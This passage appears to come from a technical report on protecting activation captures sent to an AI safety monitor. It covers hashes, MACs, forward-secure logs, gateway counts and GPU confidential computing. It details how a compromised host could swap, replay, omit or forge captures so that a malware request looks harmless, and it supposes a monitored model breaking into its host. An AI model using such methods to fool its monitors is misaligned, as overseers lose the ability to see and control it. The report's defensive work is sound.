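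Gan and Ghodsi also offer *lattice hashing*, which adds the chunk hashes together instead of arranging them in a tree. The additions can happen in any order, so the accelerator doesn't have to wait for slow chunks. But an attacker can look for a set of altered chunks whose changes cancel out in the sum, and a lattice hash has to be very long to rule this out. Sentry's lattice hashes are 64 bytes long, while the library that inspired them uses at least 2,048 bytes. A Merkle tree with 32-byte hashes is therefore safer for captures.

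### Checksum, hash, MAC or signature

The root protects the data only if an attacker cannot replace the root. The four common methods differ mainly in who could produce a false value that passes the check.

| Method | Changes it catches | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum, such as CRC-32 | Nearly all random errors | Anyone, with simple arithmetic |
| Hash sent with the data | Random errors and careless edits | Anyone who can change both the data and the hash |
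| MAC | Any change made without the key | Anyone who can read the shared key, including the monitor |
| Digital signature | Any change made without the private key | Only someone with the private key |

A checksum is enough to detect corruption from worn cables or failing memory. CRC-32 misses only about one random corruption in four billion, but an attacker can adjust four bytes of a forged capture to give it the original checksum. An unkeyed cryptographic hash makes such a forgery infeasible, but only if the hash reaches the monitor by a separate, trusted route. Otherwise, the attacker can replace the hash along with the capture.

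A MAC is usually the right choice when one organisation runs both the model and the monitor, since it is fast and both ends can hold the key. It is less suitable for an outside auditor. If an auditor produced a damning capture with a valid MAC, the laboratory could claim that the auditor had forged it. Because the auditor would also hold the key, disproving that claim would take a signature rather than a MAC.

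Signing every record may be too slow. Gan and Ghodsi needed 8.94 milliseconds to sign a single hash on a GPU. At that speed, a server signing one record after another could sign about 112 a second, but a server that handles 5,000 tokens a second and captures three layers could produce 15,000 records a second. Ordinary processors sign individual messages much faster, but it still makes sense to put a MAC on each record and sign only in batches.

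A MAC protects a capture only from parties who can't read the key. A MAC computed by host software therefore protects the capture on the network and in storage, but not from an administrator, who can read the key. Song makes the same objection to signed receipts from AI providers, which are only statements from the party under suspicion.

### What the record contains

With R as the Merkle root of the captured bytes and K as the secret key, a suitable record is

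L = Encode(request, model version, layer, token range, format, shape, counter, nonce)

tag = MAC(K, L ‖ R)

record = (L, R, tag).

The model version should be a hash of the weights and the serving configuration, including the active hooks. If the capture comes from several accelerators, the shape field should also describe the part from each one.

The last two fields protect against missing and old captures. The *counter* goes up by one with each capture, so a gap means a capture is missing and a repeated number means one has arrived twice. The *nonce* is a random number that the monitor chooses and sends to the capture code at the start of a session. Without it, an attacker could replay an entire old session with its counters in order. Using a new nonce for every capture would be slightly stronger, but the accelerator would have to wait for the monitor before each capture.

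A counter reveals a gap only when a later record arrives. If the host drops everything after capture 900, the monitor receives an unbroken sequence that ends there. Each session therefore needs a closing record that gives the total number of captures, and the monitor has to treat a session without one as incomplete.

*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes the closest published format, which is designed to catch companies that advertise one model and serve a cheaper one. For each token, the provider runs a sparse autoencoder on the activations at one published layer and keeps the 32 strongest features. It hashes them with the token's position, the model's name, the autoencoder's version, the layer, a nonce, the provider's public key, and hashes of the prompt and the reply. The provider must publish the Merkle root before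 it learns which tokens the customer will inspect.

Hashing the prompt and the reply is worth copying because it ties the record to a particular text as well as to the request number the host assigned. A live monitor can't wait for the complete reply, so its records would have to cover the tokens generated so far. In Liu's tests, the extra work slowed the forward pass by 18.5% for a single request and by at most 2.1% for a batch of 32. Those figures include running the autoencoder, which a monitor with linear probes doesn't need. The largest model tested had nine billion parameters. Liu states that the commitment alone doesn't prove that the features came from that text.

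Records that leave the organisation also need some protection for users' privacy. Someone who has the model weights could guess a prompt, compute its activations and see whether the hash matches. Song mixes a random number, or salt, into each leaf, which prevents this as long as the salt stays secret.

### Why hashing the activations alone is not enough

Suppose the capture code authenticates only the activations, and the host adds the labels afterwards. Request 7041 is for malware, and request 7042 is for a cake recipe. The accelerator produces captures A and B respectively, with valid tags MAC(K, H(A)) and MAC(K, H(B)). A compromised host can swap the labels without knowing the key K. The monitor then receives B labelled as request 7041, recomputes H(B), finds that the tag is valid and classifies request 7041 as harmless.

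The swap fails if the tag also covers the labels, because MAC(K, L ‖ H(B)) is different for every L. The attacker would need a valid tag for request 7041 paired with capture B, and none exists.

VeriLLM shows how easily a design can lose this protection. Wang and colleagues built it for networks in which strangers rent out their GPUs. Each node runs a few consecutive layers, builds a Merkle tree over its hidden state (the activations from the last of those layers), signs the root, and sends the state to a scheduler. The scheduler adds its own signature and forwards the state to the next node. If the state changes on the way, the two signatures should show who changed it.

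The paper describes the node's signature in two ways. In the first version, the node signs the request's hash, the model segment, the token's index and the root together. In the second, which the blockchain check also follows, it signs only the root. The paper allows for a dishonest scheduler, and under the second version such a scheduler could present a state the node signed for one token as the state for another, with the signature still valid. Other nodes that recompute the layers would probably notice the mismatch, but the honest node could be blamed. The paper's claim that reordering requires a forged signature therefore holds only for the first version.

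Including the labels in the MAC helps only if they are correct when the MAC is computed. In DMI-Lib, an extra kernel could hash the capture and add the 32-byte root to the descriptor before setting the "ready" flag. This would protect the values across PCIe, but the host would still match them to the labels in its queue.

To avoid accidental mix-ups, the host could write the labels to a fixed place in accelerator memory before each step, and the kernel could hash them with the activations. A lost queue entry would then no longer shift every later label, but a compromised host could still write false labels. The IDs of the tokens that the model is processing are a more trustworthy label, and they are already on the accelerator. If the kernel hashes these too, the monitor can compare them with the conversation that the capture supposedly belongs to. The monitor needs a copy of that conversation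 from a source the host doesn't control, because otherwise the host could substitute a harmless conversation along with its activations.

### A worked example

The monitor is expecting the vector for token 200 of request 7041. The record's labels are as follows.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Request | 7041 |
| Model version | Hash of the Llama 3.1 8B weights and serving configuration |
| Layer | 16, residual stream after the MLP block |
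| Token range | 200 to 200 |
| Format and shape | bfloat16, 1 × 4,096 |
| Counter | 3,187 |
| Nonce | The random number from the start of the session |

To keep the tree small, the capture code divides the 8,192 bytes into four chunks of 2,048 bytes, each holding 1,024 activations. It hashes each chunk to get h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄. It then computes h₁₂ from h₁ and h₂, h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, and the root R from h₁₂ and h₃₄. Finally, it computes the tag over the labels and R.

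While the capture is on its way to the monitor, a memory fault flips one bit of activation number 2,500, which is in the third chunk. The monitor repeats the calculation and gets the correct h₁, h₂ and h₄ but a different h₃. This changes h₃₄, which changes the root. The tag confirms that the record is intact, but the monitor's root doesn't match R, so the probe never receives the vector.

The monitor can also identify which chunk is wrong. It requests h₁₂ and h₃₄ from the capture code and confirms that they combine to give R. Only h₃₄ differs from the monitor's own value, so the fault is in the second half. The monitor then requests h₃ and h₄, confirms that they combine to give h₃₄, and finds that only h₃ differs. The capture code needs to resend only 2,048 bytes, if it still has them. For one small vector, resending everything would be simpler, but for a long prompt this can save a lot of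 traffic.

If the host instead leaves the data alone and changes the label from token 200 to token 201, the roots match but the tag check fails. If it resends last week's record for the same request number, the roots match and the tag is valid, but the nonce is wrong. The monitor therefore has to compare the labels with the values it expected, as well as verify the tag.

### Hashing on the accelerator, the host or a separate device

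A hash can only detect corruption that happens after it is computed, so hashing earlier covers more of the route. Hashing on the accelerator covers the PCIe link, the driver's transfer and all the host's buffers, while hashing on the host covers only later corruption, such as from a faulty disk or network. Hashing on the host is much simpler, though, and any programmer can add it to an existing system.

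Most of the evidence on GPU hashing comes from systems that check stored files. Sentry, from Purdue University, lets a user confirm that a downloaded model or dataset is the one its publisher signed. It checks the data after it has reached GPU memory, so it also works when files go from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU. Each thread in Sentry's first kernel hashes one chunk, and a second kernel combines the hashes in the GPU's fast on-chip memory.

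Gan and Ghodsi compared three ways of hashing a model whose layers are scattered across memory. The first copies all the layers into a single block before hashing, the second hashes each layer separately, and the third reads every layer in place using a table of addresses. Reading in place was usually fastest. For GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters, it needed 54 MB of extra memory, compared with 8,623 MB for copying.

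On an NVIDIA RTX A6000, reading in place was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the standard processor-based method on a 64-core AMD machine. The gain was largest for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, for which modern processors have special instructions, the largest speedup was 30 times on the A6000 and 52.4 times on an A100. Sentry has a clear advantage on large files, but its advantage is less impressive on small files such as captures.

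Spoczynski and Melara wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 kernels for Intel GPUs. Their system chooses among three methods according to the size of the job; one has neighbouring threads cooperate on each hash, and another has each thread compute two hashes at once. It processes models too large for GPU memory in chunks. They say that checking a 100 GB model takes seconds instead of minutes, which is too vague to give a rate. They also claim less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean over 1,000 GB/s. Sentry's results suggest that the bottleneck is the arithmetic of hashing, not memory speed as Spoczynski and Melara reason. If Sentry's slowest processor time for GPT2-XL, 26 seconds, was for SHA-3, the A6000 hashed about 89 GB/s, only 12% of its memory bandwidth.

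Much of this engineering carries over to captures. Hooks inside a recorded CUDA Graph use the same addresses each time, so a table like Sentry's would rarely need to change. DMI-Lib already gathers captures in one buffer, which removes the need for a separate copy. Developers may not have to write the hash functions, because NVIDIA's cuPQC toolkit includes SHA-2, SHA-3 and Merkle trees for GPUs. Sentry's dataset handling is an even closer match. It keeps a separate running hash for each source in small batches of mixed samples, as a capture system would have to do for each request in a batch. Hashing and signature checks took 13% of the time needed to prepare image data in batches of 32, and 5% for text.

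The main difference is that a stored model has a correct hash before anyone loads it. The publisher signs that hash once, and every user can compare against it. Nobody knows the correct hash of an activation vector until the model has produced the vector, so the check can show only that the data hasn't changed since the first hash. There is also less time to check a capture. A check can delay model loading by a few seconds, but captures arrive every few milliseconds, in memory that the engine needs to reuse. No one has shown that either system works inside a serving engine's recorded graph.

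Keys are a weak point of GPU hashing. Sentry copies the signing key from the host into GPU memory, which is acceptable because Gan and Ghodsi assume that the signer's machine is secure. On a compromised host, an attacker could copy the key before it reaches the GPU, so hashing on the accelerator would protect against faults and some bugs but not against the administrator.

A separate device, such as a network card with its own processor, can keep its key away from the host, but if it receives captures from the host, it will authenticate forged ones too. Its designer also has to decide which bytes to hash. amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing* lists four options: whole packets at the physical layer, Ethernet frames, the contents alone, or the contents after the device has reassembled them. A captured vector of 8,192 bytes takes up six standard Ethernet frames, so the device has to reassemble it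 before computing a hash that can be compared with the one in an integrity record.

### What hashing costs

Spoczynski and Melara estimate that one processor-based process would need 50–100 hours to hash 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 1.4–2.8 GB/s. Assuming that each process occupies one processor core, the table applies that rate, and the rough 89 GB/s from Sentry, to the 70-billion-parameter model whose capture traffic appears in the previous section.

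| Capture | Data rate | Processor cores | Share of one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, average load | 0.25 GB/s | 0.1–0.2 | 0.3% |
| 3 layers, burst of prompts | 2.5 GB/s | 0.9–1.8 | 3% |
| 80 layers, average load | 6.6 GB/s | 2.4–4.7 | 7% |
| 80 layers, burst of prompts | 65.5 GB/s | 24–47 | 74% |

Hashing takes little compute wherever it happens if the monitor reads only a few layers, so the choice of place can depend on security. If every layer is captured, hashing on one GPU during a burst would take most of its capacity away from the model, though spreading the work evenly over eight would reduce the share to about 9% each. These GPU figures are only a guide because they come from an older workstation card hashing a large file. An H100 hashing thousands of short vectors could be faster or slower.

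The monitor has to hash the whole capture a second time, which takes as many cores as the first hash. It cannot save time by checking a random sample of chunks, because one corrupted value in an unchecked chunk can determine the probe's output. Sampling is more useful to an auditor who wants to know whether a large archive is mostly intact.

### The gap between checking and using

A monitor can check a capture's hash correctly and still evaluate the wrong data. This can happen if the monitor checks the capture in a buffer it shares with the host, and the probe then reads the same buffer. If the contents change between the two reads, the probe gets unchecked data. Security engineers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* gap. An attacker could exploit it, but an ordinary bug can have the same effect. For example, a circular buffer may reuse the space for the next capture too soon.

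Spoczynski and Melara aim to close this gap for model files by hashing them on the accelerator that runs the model, but a sample program in their paper still has the gap. The program reads a model file and hashes it, then opens the file again to load the model. An attacker who replaces the file between the two reads gets a different model past the check.

To prevent changes between the check and use, the monitor first copies the capture and its record into private memory. It then checks the copy and gives that copy to the probe, without reading the original again. If the original changes during copying, the copy fails the check, and later changes have no effect. A monitor that checks the shared buffer before copying it can miss a change made between those two steps. Labels must be handled the same way, and any conversion to another number format must also start from the verified copy. At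 three layers and average load, copying moves a quarter of a gigabyte per second, while a server's memory can handle about 100.

Private memory protects the verified copy only if the attacker can't access that memory. If the monitor runs on the compromised host, an administrator can change the copy too, which is a good reason to put the monitor on another machine.

A similar gap exists on the accelerator if one kernel copies the activations into the staging buffer and a second kernel hashes the buffer, because other code in the same process could alter the contents in between. A combined kernel could close this gap by loading each value once and using it for both the copy and the hash. It would have to distribute the work differently from DMI-Lib's copy kernel, in which each thread moves 16 bytes at a time. Even then, the model's next layer reads the activations separately, so a matching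 hash doesn't prove that the model used the same values.

Checking before use adds a short delay, which VeriLLM avoids by letting each node start computing while it checks the signatures on its input. If a check fails, the scheduler discards every result that depended on that input. In VeriLLM's test with a 7-billion-parameter model, relaying and signing took 46 milliseconds of a 1.37-second request. A monitor could likewise run the probe on its private copy while the hash is being computed, as long as it releases the score only after the check passes.

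## What the checks prove when the host is compromised

Hashes, tags and counters catch faults, bugs and changes in transit. They prove much less against an attacker with administrator rights on the host, because the host is involved in every stage before the monitor. Stronger cryptography wouldn't help, because such an attacker doesn't need to break it.

### Where the reasoning fails

Let x be the vector that the model computed and v the vector that reached the hashing code. A monitor that accepts a capture as genuine makes four inferences, and each needs its own assumption:

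1. The received bytes match the root R in the record, so they are the bytes of v. This assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash and that both ends use the same encoding.
2. The tag over the labels and R is valid, so whoever computed it had the key K. This assumes that nobody can forge the MAC without K.
3. The genuine capture code computed the tag. This assumes that no other program can read or use K, and that nobody has altered the code.
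4. The vector v equals x, and its labels are true. This assumes that everything between the model's layer and the hashing code behaved correctly, including the driver and the inference engine.

An administrator can't break the hash function or the MAC, but can read a key in the host's memory or replace the capture code, which defeats inference 3. An administrator can also change the vector before the code hashes it, which defeats inference 4. Either way, the monitor receives well-formed bytes, a matching root and a valid tag, just as it would from an untampered run on some other input. A monitor with only the capture and its record can't distinguish tampering from such a run. It needs information the host doesn't control, such as the real prompt, a separate count of requests or a key inside hardware.

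Ordinary audit logs have the same limit. Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, set out to protect only the entries that a machine writes before it is compromised. They point out that a compromised machine writes whatever the attacker wants. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, set the same limit for logs of what AI agents do.

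Moving the key into hardware that the host can't read repairs inference 3 only if the hardware also restricts which code may use the key. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host can have any bytes tagged without stealing the key. Even with that restriction, inference 4 can fail. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) considers a server that protects a program on its main processor but has an untrusted GPU. The program can choose nonces and log the GPU's responses, but it can't ensure that the GPU behaves correctly.

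### What each check catches

The table applies when the attacker controls the host while the model is running and each capture arrives with its record. "Outside key" means the host can neither read the key nor change the code that uses it. An outside key also protects the counters and nonces, because an attacker with the key could renumber the records.

| Failure | Plain hash | MAC, key on host | MAC, outside key | Counters and nonces | Recomputation |
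|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed before hashing | No | No | No | No | Yes, beyond rounding error |
| Changed after hashing | No | No | Yes | No | Yes, beyond rounding error |
| Omitted | No | No | No | Only gaps between numbered records | No |
| Presented again | No | No | No | Yes | Only if the input was different |
| Relabelled | No | No | Only after tagging | No | Only if the input was different |
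| Taken from another computation | No | No | No | No | Only if the input was different |

When the host is compromised, neither a plain hash nor a MAC whose key is stored on the host can detect tampering, although both work well against accidental corruption. A MAC whose key is held outside the host protects a capture from the moment it is tagged, but catching every replay also requires the counter and nonce.

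Only recomputation can catch values that were already false when the code hashed them. The monitor runs the declared model again and compares the results, which requires the true input. An early commitment from the server also helps. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing scheme for rented models, the server records the scores it uses to pick each token and returns a commitment to them with the answer. This takes only about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models.

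Recomputation can still fail to detect that a capture came from a different computation if both computations had the same input. Liu analyses a provider that answers customers with a cheaper model while also running the advertised model, so that it can commit to the right activations. On Liu's test system, this took 97% as long as honest service, so a provider would save almost nothing by cheating. But an attacker who wants to hide a harmful request from a safety monitor won't mind running a second forward pass.

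Activations invented without running the model are harder to pass off as genuine than real activations from the wrong text. Liu calculates that, in the smallest model tested, invented activations would score at least 24 times the rejection threshold. A test of whether the numbers look plausible won't catch the real ones, because the model did produce them.

Even a genuine capture that passes every check can mislead the monitor, as Kramár and colleagues found when attackers adapted to their Gemini probes.

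### Protecting records from before the compromise

If an attacker takes over a host at noon, the records the host wrote that morning are still good evidence as long as the attacker can't rewrite them. A single MAC key on the host doesn't prevent rewriting, because the attacker can read the key and compute new tags for everything on the host's disks.

The simplest remedy is to send everything to the monitor immediately. Schneier and Kelsey note that the problem disappears if the host always has a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine. But connections fail and captures are large, so an operator may prefer to leave most of the archive on the host.

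For such cases, Schneier and Kelsey designed what is now called forward-secure logging. The machine uses each key for one record, derives the next key from it with a one-way function, and erases the old key. Their design also encrypts the entries. Without the encryption, and with Lⱼ as the labels and Rⱼ as the Merkle root of capture j, the steps for each record are

Yⱼ = H(Yⱼ₋₁ ‖ Lⱼ ‖ Rⱼ)

tagⱼ = MAC(Aⱼ, Yⱼ)

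Aⱼ₊₁ = H("increment" ‖ Aⱼ), then erase Aⱼ.

Each Y depends on all earlier records, so one valid tag authenticates the whole log up to that point. The monitor keeps the starting key A₀ and can derive every later key from it. An attacker who arrives after record j finds only Aⱼ₊₁ and can't invert the hash function to recover the earlier keys.

The log also needs a definite beginning and end. The machine sends A₀ to the monitor and records the monitor's reply in the log, so an attacker can't delete the whole log and claim it was never started. To close the log, the machine writes a final record and erases its last key. After that, nobody who breaks into the machine can change the log undetected.

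All this depends on old keys actually being erased. A memory snapshot or a crash dump might contain an old key, and anyone who found it could forge every record from that key onwards. Developers would have to check erasure separately for keys in accelerator memory, which ordinary host software doesn't manage.

The encryption lets an outside auditor read selected records but not alter them. Schneier and Kelsey derive each record's encryption key from its authentication key with a one-way function, so the trusted machine can give the auditor the encryption key without revealing the authentication key. The auditor still has to ask the trusted machine to check the tags, and that machine could forge the log.

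*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger for Linux servers that also replaces its keys as it runs. Many Linux loggers queue events and process them later. Earlier research showed that an attacker can gain administrator rights and alter the queue before the logger tags its contents. To prevent this, Nitro tags each event immediately.

DMI-Lib has a similar window because it leaves captures in a staging buffer until the drain thread collects them. If host software computes the tags after collection, the last captures before a takeover are unprotected. A copy kernel that also computed the tag would shorten the window to almost nothing.

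Nitro also prevents an attacker from deleting the newest records and presenting an old tag as the latest. It keeps its current tag in memory, encrypts the copies it saves to disk, and then overwrites the secrets it used to encrypt them. Each processor core has its own key and tag, so the cores don't wait for each other. The secrets for 36 cores take up only 1.2 KB. A server with several accelerators could likewise keep a separate chain of keys for each one.

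### Exposing a rewritten history

Forward-secure logging assumes that the machine is honest until a particular moment. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) allows for a logger that is dishonest from the start. It uses a *history tree*, a Merkle tree that grows with the log. After each new record, the logger signs and publishes a new root, and an auditor can demand proof that this root extends an earlier one.

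For example, a monitor might hold the root for the first three records and then receive the root for seven. The logger sends five hashes: h₁₂, which covers records 1 and 2, then h₃, h₄, h₅₆ and h₇. Combining h₁₂ and h₃, with the other positions left empty, should give the old root. Combining all five should give the new root. Both calculations use h₁₂ and h₃, so records 1 to 3 must be the same in both versions. If the logger had changed record 2 in between, it could not produce hashes that fit both roots.

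These proofs stay small as the log grows. In a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach needed about 3 KB to prove that one event was present and unchanged. With a simple chain, in which each hash covers the one before, the same proof can take 800 MB.

Someone other than the logger has to hold the roots and request the proofs. If a particular root will predictably go unchecked, the logger can tamper with the records under that root without detection. The logger could also send one history to the laboratory's monitor and another to an outside auditor, so the monitor and the auditor have to compare the roots they receive.

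Roots are small enough to store almost anywhere. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines record each other's latest chain values in their own logs, which would be easy in a cluster of servers. This exposes an attacker who controls a few of the machines, but it fails if the attacker controls them all.

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed their recorder to publish its roots on a public blockchain, for disputes in which the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust. From 100 transactions on a test network, they estimate that publishing 1,000 roots, each covering 100 events, would cost $2.30. For a server that writes 15,000 capture records a second, publishing would cost about $30,000 a day at one root per 100 records, or about $200 a day at one root a second. A laboratory that only needs to convince its own monitor can send the roots to the monitor for almost nothing.

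### A compromise at record 1,000

Suppose a host keeps its captures on disk and sends the monitor a root after every 300 records. An attacker gains administrator rights just after the host has written record 1,000 and erased that record's key. The monitor's latest root covers records 1 to 900. The table shows what the attacker can do when the host uses each method alone.

| Records | One fixed MAC key on the host | Forward-secure keys | History tree, roots at the monitor |
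|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 900 | Rewrite them undetected | No undetected rewriting | No undetected rewriting |
| 901 to 1,000 | Rewrite them undetected | No undetected rewriting | Rewrite them undetected |
| 1,001 onwards | Write anything | Write anything | Write anything |

With forward-secure keys, the attacker holds A₁₀₀₁ but can't compute A₁₀₀₀ or any earlier key. If the attacker had taken over the host before it erased A₁₀₀₀, they could also have forged record 1,000.

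Cryptography cannot stop the attacker from erasing the disk, but it can help the monitor detect the deletion. The attacker could cut the log back to record 950, whose tag is still valid, but could not add a record 951 or a closing record without A₉₅₁, so the log would stop without a proper ending. A power cut can leave the same trace, so the checks show that the log is incomplete but not why. The history tree alone would not reveal this cut, because the shortened log is still consistent with the root for 900 records. It would reveal a cut back to record 850, because the host could no longer match that root.

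Records 901 to 1,000 may be the most valuable in the log, because if the monitored model itself broke into the host, it did so with tokens it generated shortly before the takeover. With three layers captured, 100 records cover only about 33 tokens. With a history tree alone, an attacker can rewrite those records until the next root reaches the monitor, so it makes sense to add forward-secure keys.

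From record 1,001, the attacker can send the monitor harmless-looking captures with valid tags under either method. The log doesn't show where the genuine records end. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker might keep the real break-in out of the log and stage a false one hours later. An investigator who finds signs of an attack at record 5,000 therefore can't assume that the 4,999 records before it are genuine, and needs other evidence to date the compromise.

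### Counting what should exist

A counter reveals a missing record only if that record was numbered. If a compromised host switches off capture for one request and never numbers it, the sequence stays unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude completeness from their goals because their recorder protects only the events that reach it. Zhao (2026) makes the general point in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that no field in a log can reveal an event that nobody wrote down. The only way to detect such an omission is to compare the log with one from an independent source.

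For a language model, that source could be the gateway that carries users' requests and the model's replies, if it runs on a machine that the host's administrator doesn't control. The gateway would log each request's number and the lengths of its prompt and reply, so the monitor could work out how many vectors to expect.

With a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 350, the model processes 1,349 positions, because it outputs the last token of the reply without processing it. That produces 4,047 vectors if the monitor reads three layers. Many engines reuse stored results when a prompt begins with text they have already processed. If the engine reused results for the first 600 tokens, it would compute only 749 positions and produce 2,247 vectors.

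This reuse makes the count less reliable, because a compromised host could explain missing captures by reporting reuse that never happened. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem in checking customers' bills, since providers charge separately for reused tokens. Its protocol, TokenProv, makes the provider link each case of reuse to a stored state that the auditor can verify. A capture system could similarly require the record of a reused prompt to point to the earlier captures of the same text.

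A matching total doesn't prove that every call is included. Du and colleagues describe a company that resells access to models and replaces one genuine receipt with a copy of another. The bill has the right number of receipts and every signature is valid, but it omits one call and charges for another twice. A host could hide a malware request in the same way, by dropping its capture and sending the capture from a cake recipe request twice. TokenProv prevents the receipt swap by requiring exactly one receipt for each call that the provider accepted.

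TokenProv finds calls missing from the bill by having both parties sign a record whenever a call passes from one to the other. Either party can give its copy directly to the auditor, so the company that writes the bill can't hide a call just by leaving it out. In tests, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks, each of which used valid signatures, and the extra processing took 54–66 milliseconds per request. The guarantee covers only the evidence that reaches the auditor, so a call stays hidden if both parties withhold their copies.

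The comparison should run in both directions. *Hearsay* (2026) describes a check on the software that runs an AI agent and records what it does. A separate process that the software can't control keeps its own ledger of every request to the model and every reply. Entries found only in the ledger were omitted from the software's record, while entries found only in the software's record were invented or altered. For activation captures, the second kind of mismatch would be a capture with no matching request at the gateway, which could be a sign that the host is also running other computations.

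A capture system needs the independent count even if nobody attacks it, because logs also lose records under concurrent writes and heavy load. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a log silently lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. In tests by Nitro's developers, the loggers they compared it with lost between 31% and 98% of records under heavy load.

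The gateway's log can have gaps too. Zhao separates claims that the evidence supports or contradicts from those it leaves undecidable. If the gateway lost an hour of its log, the claim that the monitor received every capture from that hour would be undecidable, even if the captures' own counters had no gaps. A compromised host could also run the model for someone whose requests never pass through the gateway. Neither log would show this, so detecting it would require measuring the accelerator's activity from outside the host.

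## Using confidential computing and attestation to protect the capture

An administrator on a compromised host can forge captures because the key and the capture code are in memory the administrator controls. Confidential computing moves them into a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the host's software cannot read. The processor can also sign an attestation report on the software that the virtual machine started with. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

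NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs with the Hopper-generation H100 and included it in the newer Blackwell generation. The main purpose was to keep customers' data private in other companies' data centres, but the protection also stops the host from altering data on its way out of the GPU.

### How NVIDIA's confidential mode works

Much of the design is proprietary. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, give the company's own overview. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out many of the details by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers and comparing what they saw with its patents. Together, the two accounts give this sequence:

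1. *Protected virtual machine.* The operator switches the GPU to confidential mode and resets it. The GPU loads only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and the host then assigns the GPU to a confidential virtual machine.
2. *Firewall.* The GPU reserves a protected region of its memory and blocks the host from reading or writing it. It also hides most of its control registers.
3. *Authenticated session.* The driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU's control processor agree on a shared secret by Diffie–Hellman key exchange, which works even if others can read every message. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from this secret for different kinds of traffic.
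4. *Device certificate.* NVIDIA burns a unique private key into each GPU during manufacture. A verifier program in the virtual machine requests the certificates that link this key to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of them. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one.
5. *Signed measurements.* The GPU signs a report that contains 64 records, each with a hash of some part of its firmware or configuration.
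6. *Reference values.* The verifier downloads a signed file of the hashes that NVIDIA expects for that driver and firmware, and compares them with the report.
7. *Release.* If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to its ready state. Only then will it run CUDA programs, which include the model.

The GPU can't read the virtual machine's encrypted memory, so the two exchange data through a staging buffer in ordinary host memory. To send a capture, the GPU's copy engine encrypts it with AES-GCM, which also produces an authentication tag, and places the result in the buffer. The virtual machine fetches it, checks the tag and decrypts it. Each side keeps its own message counter and uses it in the encryption, so an old message fails the check. A message that follows a missing one should fail too, because the counters no longer agree.

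The host can read and overwrite the staging buffer, but it can't produce a valid tag for what it writes. An administrator therefore can't swap a capture undetected during the driver's transfer across PCIe or in the host's buffers, as they could on an ordinary server.

Gu and colleagues tested one H100 with AMD processors, tracing six kinds of traffic between the GPU and the virtual machine, and found some gaps in the protection. Encryption covered the contents of commands to the GPU's control processor but not the queue pointers beside them, so a hostile host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. They also scanned roughly four million register positions, and 1,042 still returned values to the host. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of those are for.

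The group couldn't check the traffic of CUDA programs, which would include the captures, because that part of NVIDIA's software is closed. The claim that captures leave the GPU encrypted and authenticated therefore depends on NVIDIA's own description. The group reported its findings to NVIDIA before publication.

### Where the capture code, key and monitor would sit

No published system seems to use this mode to authenticate captures for a monitor, but the parts could be combined fairly easily. The inference engine, the driver and the capture library would run inside the confidential virtual machine. The copy kernel would write activations to a staging ring in the GPU's protected memory, and the copy engine would encrypt them on their way to the virtual machine. The monitor would run on a separate machine and receive each capture with its integrity record.

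The virtual machine would generate the key K in its own memory. If the designer wants to hash on the GPU, the virtual machine can encrypt K and send it there. This fixes the weakness in Sentry, which copies its signing key to the GPU, where a compromised host could read it. Hashing in the virtual machine after decryption would be simpler and nearly as safe against the host, since AES-GCM already protects the transfer, but hashing on the GPU would catch more bugs in the capture software.

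The monitor can't rely on the GPU's own AES-GCM tags. The driver holds the same keys as the GPU, so software in the virtual machine could forge a tag. The monitor also wouldn't have a key to check the tags.

DMI-Lib would need some changes. According to Gu and colleagues, once a GPU program has used protected memory, the hardware blocks it from accessing unprotected memory. DMI-Lib's copy kernel writes its descriptors directly into host memory when it can, which this rule appears to forbid. The library could keep the descriptors on the GPU and send them with the captures, but the drain thread would then detect ready data later.

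A monitor could also run its probes inside the virtual machine and receive only signed scores. On an ordinary host, the monitor could put little trust in these scores because it would have nothing to check them against. With attestation, the monitor at least learns which probe code was loaded. This arrangement also suits a provider that has promised to keep users' activations inside the protected environment.

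The protection only covers attacks from outside the virtual machine. Someone who can log in as administrator inside it can read K, replace the capture code in memory and do everything else that a host administrator could do on an ordinary server. Gu and colleagues note that the GPU's security also depends on the virtual machine that configures it. The monitored model could do the same damage if it gained control of the virtual machine, so any tools it uses to run code should be on a different machine.

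The virtual machine's software should exclude remote login and block unapproved programs. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026) describes a way to block unapproved programs in Kubernetes, which many companies use to distribute programs across servers. Kubernetes can instruct a protected machine to run any package, but a program inside that machine checks each package's hash against a signed list and rejects any package that isn't on it.

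The host also still controls whether the virtual machine runs. It can cut off power, delay captures or drop them on the network. It could also send a request for malware to a second, unprotected server that runs the same model and makes no captures. Detecting this still requires comparing the captures with an independent log at the gateway.

### Tying a key to an attestation report

The attestation report has to identify the key used to sign captures. Otherwise, an attacker could forward a genuine report from an approved virtual machine to the monitor along with their own key, and the monitor would accept captures the attacker had signed.

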